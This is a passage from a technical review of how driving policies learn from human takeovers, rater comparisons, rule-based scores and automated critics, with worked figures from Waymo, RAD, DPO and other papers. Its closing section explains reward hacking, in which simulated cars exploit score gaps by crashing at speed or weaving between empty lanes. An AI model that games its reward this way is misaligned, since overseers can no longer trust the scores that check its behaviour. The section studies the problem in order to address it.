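Developers have to judge how long before a takeover the mistake began. Ren and colleagues used six seconds. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used one second, with a model that produces a short verbal instruction before it steers. No expert was driving during that second, so they had no correct action for the model to copy and instead gave it a warning to learn, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Together with further training in reconstructed takeover scenes, this raised the driving score on a simulated benchmark by 4.93 points over the earlier model SimLingo, to 89.72, and lengthened the average time to collision by 11.76 per cent. Their expert was a program with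 access to the simulator's exact data, and it took over under fixed rules, for example when it predicted a collision within a second. Human supervisors lack that data and are less consistent, and many of their takeovers concern navigation rather than danger.

### Extending one takeover to predicted states

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) consider what comes after the moment of takeover rather than what came before it. Their simulator predicts the car's path over the next second if it continues as it is, and shows it to the supervisor as a line of dots. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes control before the car gets there.

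Early intervention keeps the car safe, but because the car never enters the dangerous states, the supervisor never demonstrates what to do in them. The method therefore assumes that the supervisor's preference at the moment of takeover, such as steering left rather than going straight, probably also holds in the next few predicted states. Each takeover produces one comparison for the current state and one for each of the first L predicted states. The policy trains on these comparisons with a preference loss while also imitating the supervisor's actions.

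A small L means the comparisons cover few of the dangerous states, but the assumption fails when L is large. For example, steering left to avoid a parked van is right for a moment but, if continued, takes the car into oncoming traffic. Performance in the driving simulator was best at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds.

Cai and colleagues compared their method with the earlier Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which learns a value function that discourages behaviour likely to lead to an intervention. Both methods learned from a human supervisor over 10,000 simulated steps. The table lists them alongside the method that used real takeovers.

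| Method | Source of takeovers | Human data used | Success rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, as tested by Cai and colleagues | Person supervising a simulator | 4,900 steps | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning, Cai and colleagues | Person supervising a simulator | 2,900 steps | 76% |
| Revised pre-takeover targets, Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers on Chinese roads | 11,162 takeover segments | 81.6%, up from 70.9% |

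The last row isn't comparable with the others because the scenes, the cars and the definition of success all differ. The first two rows differ by 30 points, well beyond the variation across five training runs (standard deviations of 7 and 8 points). Plain behaviour cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a test route, while the human expert completed 95 per cent. In a separate experiment where a trained network replaced the person, removing the preference loss cut the success rate from 81 to 42 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from the comparisons.

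All of this happened in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor knows the best action and carries it out accurately. For real cars, Cai and colleagues propose a simpler predictor that treats all other traffic as stationary. It worked nearly as well in their simulator, at 78 per cent. But it would assume that a child running towards the road was standing still, so the dots could show a safe path until she stepped out.

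### What a takeover leaves out

Suppose a safety driver brakes as the car approaches a stopped school bus. The log shows that she braked, but not whether the software was about to brake half a second later. She may also have braked harder than necessary, or too late for the children at the kerb to feel comfortable. A policy that copies her learns one adequate response that may be far from the best. If the car saved the software's planned path, it gives some indication of what would have happened, but the software would have replaced that plan many times before reaching the bus.

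Other dangers leave no trace because the supervisor doesn't notice them. People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. In laboratory tasks such as searching X-ray images of bags, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction in the Tempe crash as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a system that usually works.

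In an invented example, an early version of the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, and its supervisors miss 2 per cent of these errors. A later version makes one every 10,000 miles, but by then the supervisors miss 20 per cent. Over a million miles, the early version produces 9,800 takeovers and 200 missed errors, and the later one produces 80 takeovers and 20 missed errors. The later version is much safer, but the takeover records leave out a larger share of its dangerous errors.

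Drivers are also more likely to miss an error when its cause affects them too, so the missed fifth is not a random sample. If glare hides the stop arm from both the camera and the driver, the software drives on and the driver doesn't intervene. Cars that save recordings only around takeovers will then keep no record of the event, unless an unrelated takeover follows within half a minute. In that case the recording may survive, but Ren and colleagues' method treats everything more than six seconds before a takeover as normal driving to be imitated. They did not measure drivers' attention, so their results don't show how often this happens.

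### Replaying the scene without the driver

Developers can use counterfactual replay to investigate what would have happened without the takeover. They reconstruct the scene in a simulator from the logged sensor data, start the software just before the driver stepped in, and let it continue. At each step, the simulator moves the car according to the software's plan and generates the images and lidar points the car's sensors would record from the new position. If the car hits something, the takeover was probably necessary.

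That conclusion depends on the reconstruction being accurate, on the simulated car braking and steering like the real one, and on the software starting in the same internal state. The hardest assumption to justify is that other people would have moved the same way whatever the tested car did. In Ren and colleagues' replays, the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths, which include reactions to the takeover. If the driver braked and a pedestrian then crossed in front of her, the pedestrian will cross in the replay even if the software keeps going, and the simulator will record a collision that a real pedestrian might have avoided by waiting. The error can also make the test easier. A following car that slowed because the driver braked will slow in the replay even if the software doesn't brake, leaving the software more room than it would have had.

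*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested driving policies among replayed traffic and separated the collisions that the policy caused from the rest, many of which happen when a replayed car hits the tested car from behind. One policy collided in 2.0 per cent of scenes but was at fault in only 0.7 per cent, so roughly two-thirds of its collisions were not its fault under the benchmark's rules. Those rules are imperfect, since a car that stops abruptly for no reason may also escape blame if it is hit from behind.

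Simulated traffic that reacts to the self-driving car avoids the worst of these effects. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car keep a safe gap to the one ahead. The results then depend on how well the formula matches real drivers, including inattentive ones. If a crash happens with replayed traffic but not with reacting traffic, the developer learns that the outcome depended on how another driver would have responded, which the takeover log doesn't show.

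### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

The same paper examines how little human driving a policy needs if it gets most of its experience from self-play. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulation, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The reward was plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road.

A policy can earn that reward while driving in ways that no person would expect, such as in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a behaviour-cloned policy on about 30 minutes of recorded driving and froze it as an anchor. They then trained a new policy by self-play and penalised it for departing from the anchor. The penalty is proportional to

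D = Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

where τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the new policy give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. If the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has D = 0.37. One that reverses the anchor's probabilities has D = 1.76. The penalty applies in the states that the new policy reaches, which plain behaviour cloning cannot offer.

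Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The team then tested the policies on 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic. The policy trained by self-play without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.7 per cent for the version that also used 30 minutes of human data. SMART, an imitation-learning model trained on 52 days of driving, caused one in 1.6 per cent. But adding the 30 minutes of data increased the share of scenes in which the policy left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The two kinds of failure add up to 2.7 per cent without human data and 2.1 per cent with it, a smaller improvement than for collisions alone. In a set of 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the policies anchored to human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

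It is less clear how much self-play itself contributes. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against replayed traffic caused even fewer collisions in replay (0.2 to 0.3 per cent) but more when they drove among copies of themselves (0.8 to 1.2 per cent). *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among replayed and rule-based traffic.

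The half hour of human driving seems to teach the policy a driving style. Without this anchor, the policy rushed, finishing its scenes in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with it. The anchored policies kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. A short recording can teach these habits because drivers show them almost continuously. Training also used more human data than the 30 minutes, since the road maps, starting positions and destinations in the simulation all came from recorded human driving.

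Half an hour of human driving is unlikely to teach a policy a rule that applies only in an unusual situation. At 30 miles an hour, the recording covers 15 miles. If drivers met a stopped school bus once every 100 miles, which is surely too often for most roads, there would still be an 86 per cent chance that the recording contained none. A longer recording wouldn't help this particular policy either. Its inputs describe its own state, the nearest road users, and the edges, lanes and lines of the road, but not a stop arm or flashing lights, and its reward has no penalty for passing a bus. A developer could add those inputs and a penalty, but the rule would then come from the developer rather than from the recorded driving.

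## Learning from human ratings and comparisons of driving

A developer can ask people to judge several paths through a scene with a school bus, instead of writing a penalty for passing the bus. Developers first choose which scenes to use, because most driving is uneventful and raters' time is expensive. A path generator then proposes several manoeuvres for each scene. At the school bus, one path might stop ten metres short, another might creep past at walking pace, and another might continue at 35 miles an hour. People compare these paths in pairs or score each one. Engineers fit a reward model to the judgements, then train the policy to choose paths that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

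### Turning comparisons into scores

A rater who compares two paths only picks a winner, so engineers need a formula that links the scores they want to the choices they have. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), with d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r is the score of a path. If two paths have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring path a 73 per cent chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88 per cent, and a difference of 5 gives it over 99 per cent. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a comparison can't show whether the preferred path was good.

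Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, set out the standard way to fit the scores. Each comparison gets a label μ, which is 1 if the rater preferred A, 0 if they preferred B and 0.5 for a tie. Training then minimizes

−μ ln p − (1 − μ) ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that A wins. If the model puts A ahead by 1 and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.31. If the rater prefers B, it is 1.31. The reward model itself is a network that takes in the scene and the path.

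### Training the policy on the scores

With the reward model fixed, engineers look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − βD, where D = Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the scene, y is a path, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, which is usually trained by imitation. D is the same kind of penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues used to anchor self-play, but with the two policies swapped. It keeps the new policy close to the kind of driving that raters have seen. Elsewhere the reward model's scores are less reliable, and a policy in training can exploit the reward model's errors.

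The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

If the starting policy stops for the bus half the time and otherwise drives past, a score difference of 1 in favour of stopping raises the chance of a stop to 73 per cent when β = 1. If the starting policy stops only 1 per cent of the time, the same difference raises that chance to 2.7 per cent. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the chance to 99.6 per cent in this second case, but would also magnify every mistake in the reward model tenfold.

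### Doing without the reward model

The last formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every path in a scene, so it cancels when two paths are compared. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use the same relation for individual actions. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023:

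L = −ln σ(β{ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − ln[π(l)/π₀(l)]}), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

where w is the preferred path and l the rejected one. Training adjusts the policy directly, so engineers need no separate reward model. At the start π equals π₀, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two paths change relative to each other, so it falls even if the preferred path becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. The probability they lose then goes to other paths, which may include some that nobody has compared.

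### TrajHF: teaching an assertive style

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used human feedback to make a policy drive more assertively. The team, from the carmaker Li Auto and Chinese universities, called the method TrajHF. Asking people to label driving styles from scratch proved inefficient, so the team turned to takeovers, where a human driver takes control from the system. The takeovers were sorted into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and helped the team find scenes in which style matters, such as overtaking through the opposite lane. The team then used rules to pick out the frames where the driver began to change speed or direction, and people checked random samples. The dataset of "aggressive" driving had 4,489 clips, including 3,835 for training.

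Training used neither comparisons between candidate paths nor a learned reward model. The policy generated eight paths for each scene, and the reward for a path was its closeness to the one the human driver had taken. Half the weight went to the average distance between the two and half to the distance at the end. Training then made a path more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

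A small imitation term kept the policy close to its starting point. Each path's advantage is calculated relative to the other paths in its group, so the best of eight bad paths still gets a positive value. If all eight drive past a school bus when they should stop, training reinforces the one closest to what the human did.

People compared paths only in the final test. Five professional annotators saw paths from two policies without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched the required style or called a tie. The team had hand-picked the 199 test clips because the starting policy's driving in them was far from that style. The annotators judged the tuned policy at least as good as the starting policy 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for a policy that learned from the same data by imitation.

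An unchanged policy would score 100 per cent because ties count as successes. The result means the tuned policy was worse in about a quarter of the judgements, but it doesn't show how often it was better. The annotators also judged style, not safety. In one published example, the tuned policy moves into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users whom the starting policy had tended to follow.

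The tuning also narrowed the range of paths the policy proposed. On the test clips of assertive driving, Li and colleagues' measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The average path came closer to the human's, but the best path in each set was further from it than before. The paper's headline score of 93.95 on NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded drives, apparently belongs to the path generator before this tuning.

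### Waymo's rater feedback score

Xu and colleagues collected direct human scores for the rare scenes in Waymo's dataset. The search that found these scenes relied partly on automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map, so it could miss events absent from those labels. After human review, the dataset held 4,021 clips in eleven categories, including road works, cut-ins and special vehicles. Waymo published the ratings for the 479 clips set aside for validation.

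A labeller first watched the whole clip and marked the moment when the critical event became visible. A prediction model generated up to 64 paths from that moment, and software reduced them to a varied set, usually of fewer than twelve. Labellers kept three, at least one of which had to be a good response. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more if a path had several faults.

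To score a new path, software measures how far it is from each rated path after three seconds and again after five. If the rated path has a score of s, the new path gets

s × 0.1^m, where m = max(0, max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1)

Δ is the distance between the two paths, along the road or across it, and τ is the tolerance. For rated paths that start at 25 miles an hour or more, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At very low speeds, these tolerances are halved. A path within the tolerance gets the full score, and one at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. The software takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages it over the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

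Because of the tolerance, a path that fails to stop short of a school bus can score as well as one that does. Suppose a rated path with a score of 10 brakes from 25 miles an hour and stops five metres short of the bus. A new path that is three metres further along after three seconds and seven metres further along after five would also score 10, even though it would then be two metres past the front of the bus.

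Xu and colleagues tested the score by checking that it rose when they made changes to a model that they expected to help. Fine-tuning on the rare clips, adding cameras and sampling several answers raised the score from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that the score responds to improvements, but not that people would rate new paths the same way.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether a model's path added any threat compared with the human driver's path, using 151 of the validation scenes. In the tenth of scenes with the highest rater feedback scores, 40 per cent of the model's paths added threat. In one case, both the model's path and the rated path with a score of 10 failed to yield to a cyclist, while the human driver yielded.

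The paper defines a threat broadly and promotes its own measure as a replacement for Waymo's. It reports added threats in 65 per cent of the paths from its version of Poutine, one of the leading models on Waymo's benchmark. But at most half of those paths can have involved a collision risk, since threats in the collision category appeared in only 17 per cent of scenes. Driving-quality problems appeared in 33 per cent. Even 17 per cent is a high rate for a model with an average score of 7.89 out of 10.

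### Preferences that come from rules

Some papers describe preference learning in which no person compares anything. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, calculated their preferences with NAVSIM's scoring formula:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1. The collision and drivable-area terms multiply the rest, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero, regardless of progress or comfort.

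Shang and colleagues' policy chooses among 8,192 standard paths. It first learned from a combination of this score and closeness to the human driver's path. For the DPO stage, the software sampled 1,024 paths per scene and took the one with the best combined score as the preferred path. The rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those that scored below 0.3. Such a path resembles the human's but hits something or leaves the road, an error that imitation barely penalizes.

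DPO raised the average NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. A simpler method, pairing the best path with the worst, gave 89.3. Some improvement was expected, because the test uses the same formula that produced the training preferences. On Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark of simulated routes, the final policy completed 30.6 per cent of routes successfully, barely more than an earlier model called TCP, which completed 30.0 per cent.

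Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, labelled paths individually instead of pairing two from each scene, so the policy could learn from many more. Their software took the quarter of candidate paths closest to the human's and labelled each as desirable, undesirable or neither, using a reward built from similar rules. The policy then learned to make desirable paths more likely and undesirable ones less likely, which raised its NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6.

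Rules can score thousands of paths consistently wherever a simulator has the positions of all the objects, but they only teach what is in the formula. NAVSIM's formula has no term for a stop arm. If a path that stops for the bus gets 0.3 for progress and full marks for everything else, it scores 0.71, while a path that goes past the bus without hitting anyone scores 1. In Shang and colleagues' method, stopping could still be the preferred choice if the recorded driver stopped, because the method also considers closeness to the human's path. But the path past the bus would never be the rejected one, because its score is far above the 0.3 cutoff for rejection.

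Human raters can give that path a lower score even if no one has written a rule about stop arms. They can also judge scenes that the formula handles badly. Xu and colleagues note that time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and that leaving the road slightly can be the right response to an emergency.

### Disagreement and hindsight

Raters often disagree. In Sun and colleagues' test, three researchers on the project labelled the same paths, and their answers matched in 79 per cent of scenes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The team had already removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future and set aside those marked "not sure". Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent and found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. Training might have helped them, since two of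 the researchers had also been inconsistent until they received more examples.

Some disagreements were about how much risk is acceptable, but others came from mistakes. A few annotators mistook a two-way road for a one-way road, and some missed a small swerve towards traffic cones because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully. A reward model cannot distinguish these mistakes from differences in risk tolerance. If three raters in four miss a school bus's stop arm because it is seen edge-on, and prefer the path that keeps moving, the Bradley–Terry model fits their votes best when passing the bus scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than stopping. Hiring more raters who make the same mistake makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

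Raters may also judge a path using information the driver could not have had. Waymo's raters could move through the clip and check each path against what other road users did next. If a path passes close to a parked van at 30 miles an hour and nobody steps out from behind it in the recording, the path looks harmless, although a careful driver would have slowed down. Waymo asked raters to consider unsafe conditions as well as collisions, so some would probably have marked it down anyway. Other people in the recording were also reacting to the real car, which causes the same problem as in counterfactual replay.

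Sun and colleagues showed annotators only the second before the decision, which removes most of the hindsight. But annotators also saw the human driver's path, and braking in that path hints at what happened next. Using the driver as the standard can also hide a mistake that the driver and the model both make. If the driver went past the school bus, a model that does the same is counted as adding no threat.

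### Comfort against safety

A single score combines comfort and safety, so raters trade one against the other, even unintentionally. Under Waymo's standard deductions, a path with one safety fault scores 8, and so does a path on which the car brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. A path on which the car creeps past a stopped school bus loses points for being both unsafe and illegal, leaving 6 before any extra deduction. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

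Averaging makes the trade worse when the dangerous scene is rare. In a test of 1,000 scenes, only one might have a stopped school bus. One version of the software might stop for the bus but lose 10 points for braking unnecessarily in ten other scenes. Another might drive smoothly everywhere but lose 4 points for passing the bus. The second version has the higher average, so a developer who relied on that number would release it. NAVSIM's multiplication prevents this kind of trade within a scene, but its published results are still averages over scenes.

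Comfort is also hard to judge from a screen. A rater can see that a car stopped quickly, but cannot feel whether the braking was hard enough to throw a bag off the seat.

### Scenes that nobody compared

If no comparison includes a stopped bus, the judgements don't determine how the reward model will score driving past one. A simple model makes this clear:

r = 0.5 × (progress in tens of metres) − b × (harsh braking) − c × (1 if the car passes an active stop arm, otherwise 0)

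When neither path in a comparison passes a stop arm, the last term is zero for both, so every value of c fits the judgements equally well. If training starts with c = 0, it stays there. At a school bus with its stop arm out, the path that drives past gets 40 metres further than the path that stops. If both brake gently and c = 0, driving past scores 2 points more, and the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that it will be preferred. With c = 10, the model would fit the same comparisons equally well but score stopping 8 points higher.

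Further comparisons of ordinary driving would improve the estimate of b but not of c. Estimating c requires comparisons where the bus is present and one path stops while the other drives past, because c cancels if both paths stop or both drive past. Raters can therefore prefer stopping only if the path generator produces a path that stops.

A neural network doesn't have a separate number for stop arms, so its score at the bus depends on which familiar scenes the bus resembles. It might treat the flashing red lights like a red traffic light, which would favour stopping, or treat the bus like a parked lorry on the other side of the road, which would favour driving past. The training comparisons don't determine which it will do, but engineers can find out by testing it. DPO has the same limitation, because training on other scenes changes the policy's behaviour at the bus only as a side effect.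 Keeping the policy close to the starting policy helps only if the starting policy already stopped for the bus.

Waymo's rater feedback score doesn't generalize to new scenes, because it is calculated from rated paths in the same scene. Even in a rated scene, any path far from all three rated ones gets 4 points, so a sensible manoeuvre that no rater considered gets the same score as a turn in the wrong direction.

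### Rare scenes, reasons and safety labels

Developers can fill such gaps by collecting the missing judgements. In the simple model, a single comparison between stopping and driving past gives some information about c, so a few well-chosen scenes can provide more information about it than thousands of ordinary ones.

Some evidence suggests that human judgements of rare scenes improve driving models, but their effect is hard to isolate. Poutine's developers used the rater feedback score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the model scored 7.99 on Waymo's benchmark. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the reward. However, the models also had different training data, and HMVLM scored 7.74 without any reinforcement learning. Poutine was also trained to maximize the same score used to compare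 the models, so its higher result doesn't necessarily mean that it drives better.

Asking raters for a reason can show how much a preference matters. Kazantzidis and colleagues had people compare short segments of a simulated car-racing game and say whether each was safe. In an example of their labelling scheme, the label is 0.75 when a rater prefers A for an ordinary reason and 1 when B is unsafe. A label of 0.75 fits best when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. With a label of 1, a larger difference always fits better, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

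Tests with real users showed that these reasons could make the car drive more safely, though performance or other aspects of safety sometimes got worse. The segments came from a learned simulator in which a person could drive into trouble. But the reasons came from a fixed list, with options such as driving onto the grass, so a rater can't choose "passed an active stop arm" unless a designer has included it. Free text would avoid that restriction. Waymo's labellers wrote short explanations of why they chose each critical moment, but the rater feedback score doesn't use them.

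Gong and colleagues separate safety from preference. Raters say which of two segments they prefer and also label each one as safe or unsafe. If the car creeps past the school bus in one segment and passes it at full speed in the other, and the rater prefers the first, that preference alone would make creeping past more likely. Labelling both segments unsafe trains the policy to avoid both. The policy learns from the preferences but has to satisfy a constraint based on the safety labels. They report that, in control tasks with synthetic and real human feedback, their policies were safe and earned higher rewards than those of competing methods.

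They also weight the labels so that many safe segments don't outweigh a few unsafe ones. With 990 safe segments and 10 unsafe ones, each unsafe segment counts 99 times as much as a safe one if the two groups have equal total weight. If none of the 10 unsafe segments shows a car passing a school bus, the extra weight goes to other dangers.

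## Extending human judgement with simulators and automated critics

Raters can score a few well-chosen scenes but cannot watch everything a fleet does. Waymo reports that its critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation. If a rater spent one minute on each tenth of a mile, reviewing a million road miles would take about 100 working years, and reviewing ten billion simulated miles would take about a million working years.

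Developers leave most of the judging to critics, automated systems that score or flag driving during training or after deployment. A critic can be a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a set of written rules, or a large model trained to spot bad driving. It extends human judgement only where it scores or flags driving as careful people would, and developers have few human judgements of rare situations to check this against.

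### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post, describes a driver model, a simulator model and a critic model, which Waymo adapts from a single base, the Waymo Foundation Model. Part of this base combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part is a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and Waymo's own driving data. It helps with scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but the car should turn round or take another route.

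The adapted models, called teachers, are too large to run in a car in real time, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo therefore uses distillation, which trains a smaller student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Waymo hasn't published its training formula, but a common choice for a yes-or-no judgement is the loss that fits reward models to human comparisons, with the teacher's probability in place of the rater's label. This loss is lowest when the student gives the same probability as the teacher. If the teacher gives a 0.6 chance that a clip shows bad driving, the student is trained to match that uncertainty, which a plain "bad" label would leave out. The teacher can also score recordings that nobody has labelled. But the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. If the teacher gives 0.02 to a clip of a car passing a stop arm seen edge-on, the student is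 trained to give 0.02 as well.

Waymo describes two loops that use these models. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the driver by reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, where other road users react to the car. The simulator and critic supply the rewards and penalties. The outer loop starts on real roads, where the critic flags poor driving by cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, retrains the driver on them, and tests the new version in simulation, where the critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The new version goes through a separate safety review before release.

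The critic therefore acts twice in the outer loop. If it misses an event, that event can enter the loop only by another route, and if it wrongly approves a fix, the later review has to catch the mistake. The teacher version also builds evaluation datasets automatically, so its blind spots could carry over into the tests.

All of this comes from Waymo, which gives no figures for how often its critic misses bad driving or raises false alarms, or for how much either loop improves the driver. Waymo also announced its newer simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 video model, without benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

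Waymo also doesn't mention human raters in the December post. It used trained raters for its public dataset, but hasn't said whether similar ratings train the critic, or who generates the better alternatives. In August 2026 Waymo said that the critic lets engineers concentrate on the most complex cases, that riders and communities also give feedback, and that expert judgement plays a part in release decisions. It didn't say how often people check the critic's assessments, or whether they review driving that the critic didn't flag. These omissions matter more as the driver learns less from people directly. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a human driver than those recordings cover.

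Retraining on flagged failures can also change behaviour elsewhere. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, argue that fine-tuning with rewards or preferences gives no guarantee against collisions and can erase abilities the policy already had. They froze the original policy and trained a correction that acts only in situations where that policy would eventually crash but the car can still recover. In simulations of 1,708 urban scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48 per cent. Their safety guarantee assumes that the software can identify these situations exactly, but in practice it estimates them with neural networks.

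### RAD: trial and error in rebuilt traffic

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for a smaller published system. The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, collected 2,000 hours of human driving and selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They rebuilt each clip with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can redraw from new viewpoints. They trained the driving policy in 3,968 of these scenes and kept the other 337 for testing. The camera views changed as the simulated car moved, but other traffic only repeated its recorded movements.

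The reward consisted of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far from that path's direction. Any of these ended the run.

A penalty often comes some time after the mistake that caused it, so training has to pass the blame back to earlier actions. RAD does this with an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected:

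A_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Here r is the reward, V is a network's estimate of the reward still to come from a state s, and γ and λ control how quickly a penalty's effect on earlier actions fades. With γλ = 0.9, a collision that produces δ = −1 four steps later adds −0.66 to the advantage of the current action. Training makes actions with a negative advantage less likely. In RAD, the penalty for hitting a moving object adjusts only how the car chooses its speed, and the other three penalties adjust only how it steers.

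The team alternated this training with ordinary imitation. The table converts the published collision ratios into numbers of test scenes.

| Training after the initial imitation stage | Scenes with a collision, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48 |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 30 |
| Eight reinforcement steps per imitation step | 42 |
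| Version without the penalty for hitting moving objects | 80 |

VADv2, the best of the earlier imitation-based models in the comparison, collided in 91 scenes. The figure of 30 may be slightly too low, because the team seems to have compared training mixtures on the same scenes it used for the final result. Even so, the improvement over imitation is too large to be chance. Without the penalty for hitting moving objects, though, the policy collided about as often as with imitation alone.

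None of the four penalties covers traffic law. RAD measures how far the car is from the nearest point on the human driver's path, regardless of when the driver was there. Suppose the driver waits twenty seconds for a school bus and then continues past it. A car that follows the same path without stopping gets no penalty unless it hits something. Only the imitation steps would favour stopping.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same university and company, uses one network to propose 32 paths and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, to score them. The safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of a run. A second reward covers progress and is highest when the car gets 5 to 10 per cent further than the human driver, so a car that stops exactly where the driver stopped loses 0.05 of a possible 1. To save computing time, the main simulator shifts the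 car's internal bird's-eye map instead of drawing new camera images.

On 512 difficult scenes, the collision rate fell from 53.3 per cent for the team's imitation-trained planner to 23.4 per cent. These rates don't measure performance on ordinary roads, because the team chose scenes in which its pre-trained planner had struggled. That choice may also have exaggerated the improvement. On a shared benchmark of 256 reconstructed scenes, RAD-2 collided in 25.0 per cent and RAD in 28.1 per cent, a difference of eight scenes that could easily be due to chance.

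### When training finds the errors in a score

Gaps in a reward become more serious when a policy trains against it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The cause can be an error in the score, or a bug or missing constraint in the simulated world. The policy doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

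Suppose a critic scores one dangerous path in 1,000 above every safe path. A policy that proposes 32 dangerous paths has a 3 per cent chance of including one of these misjudged paths, and a policy that proposes 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. If one is included, the software will choose it because it has the highest score. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 1,000 paths and makes the policy more likely to repeat those that score well. A critic that is accurate on ordinary driving can therefore still be wrong about the driving that results from using its scores.

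*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives simple examples from a simulated highway. With a large reward for speed, cars accelerated constantly and soon crashed. After the researchers reduced the speed reward, the cars learned to change lanes to survive longer, but they kept switching between empty lanes. The researchers had to add a reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

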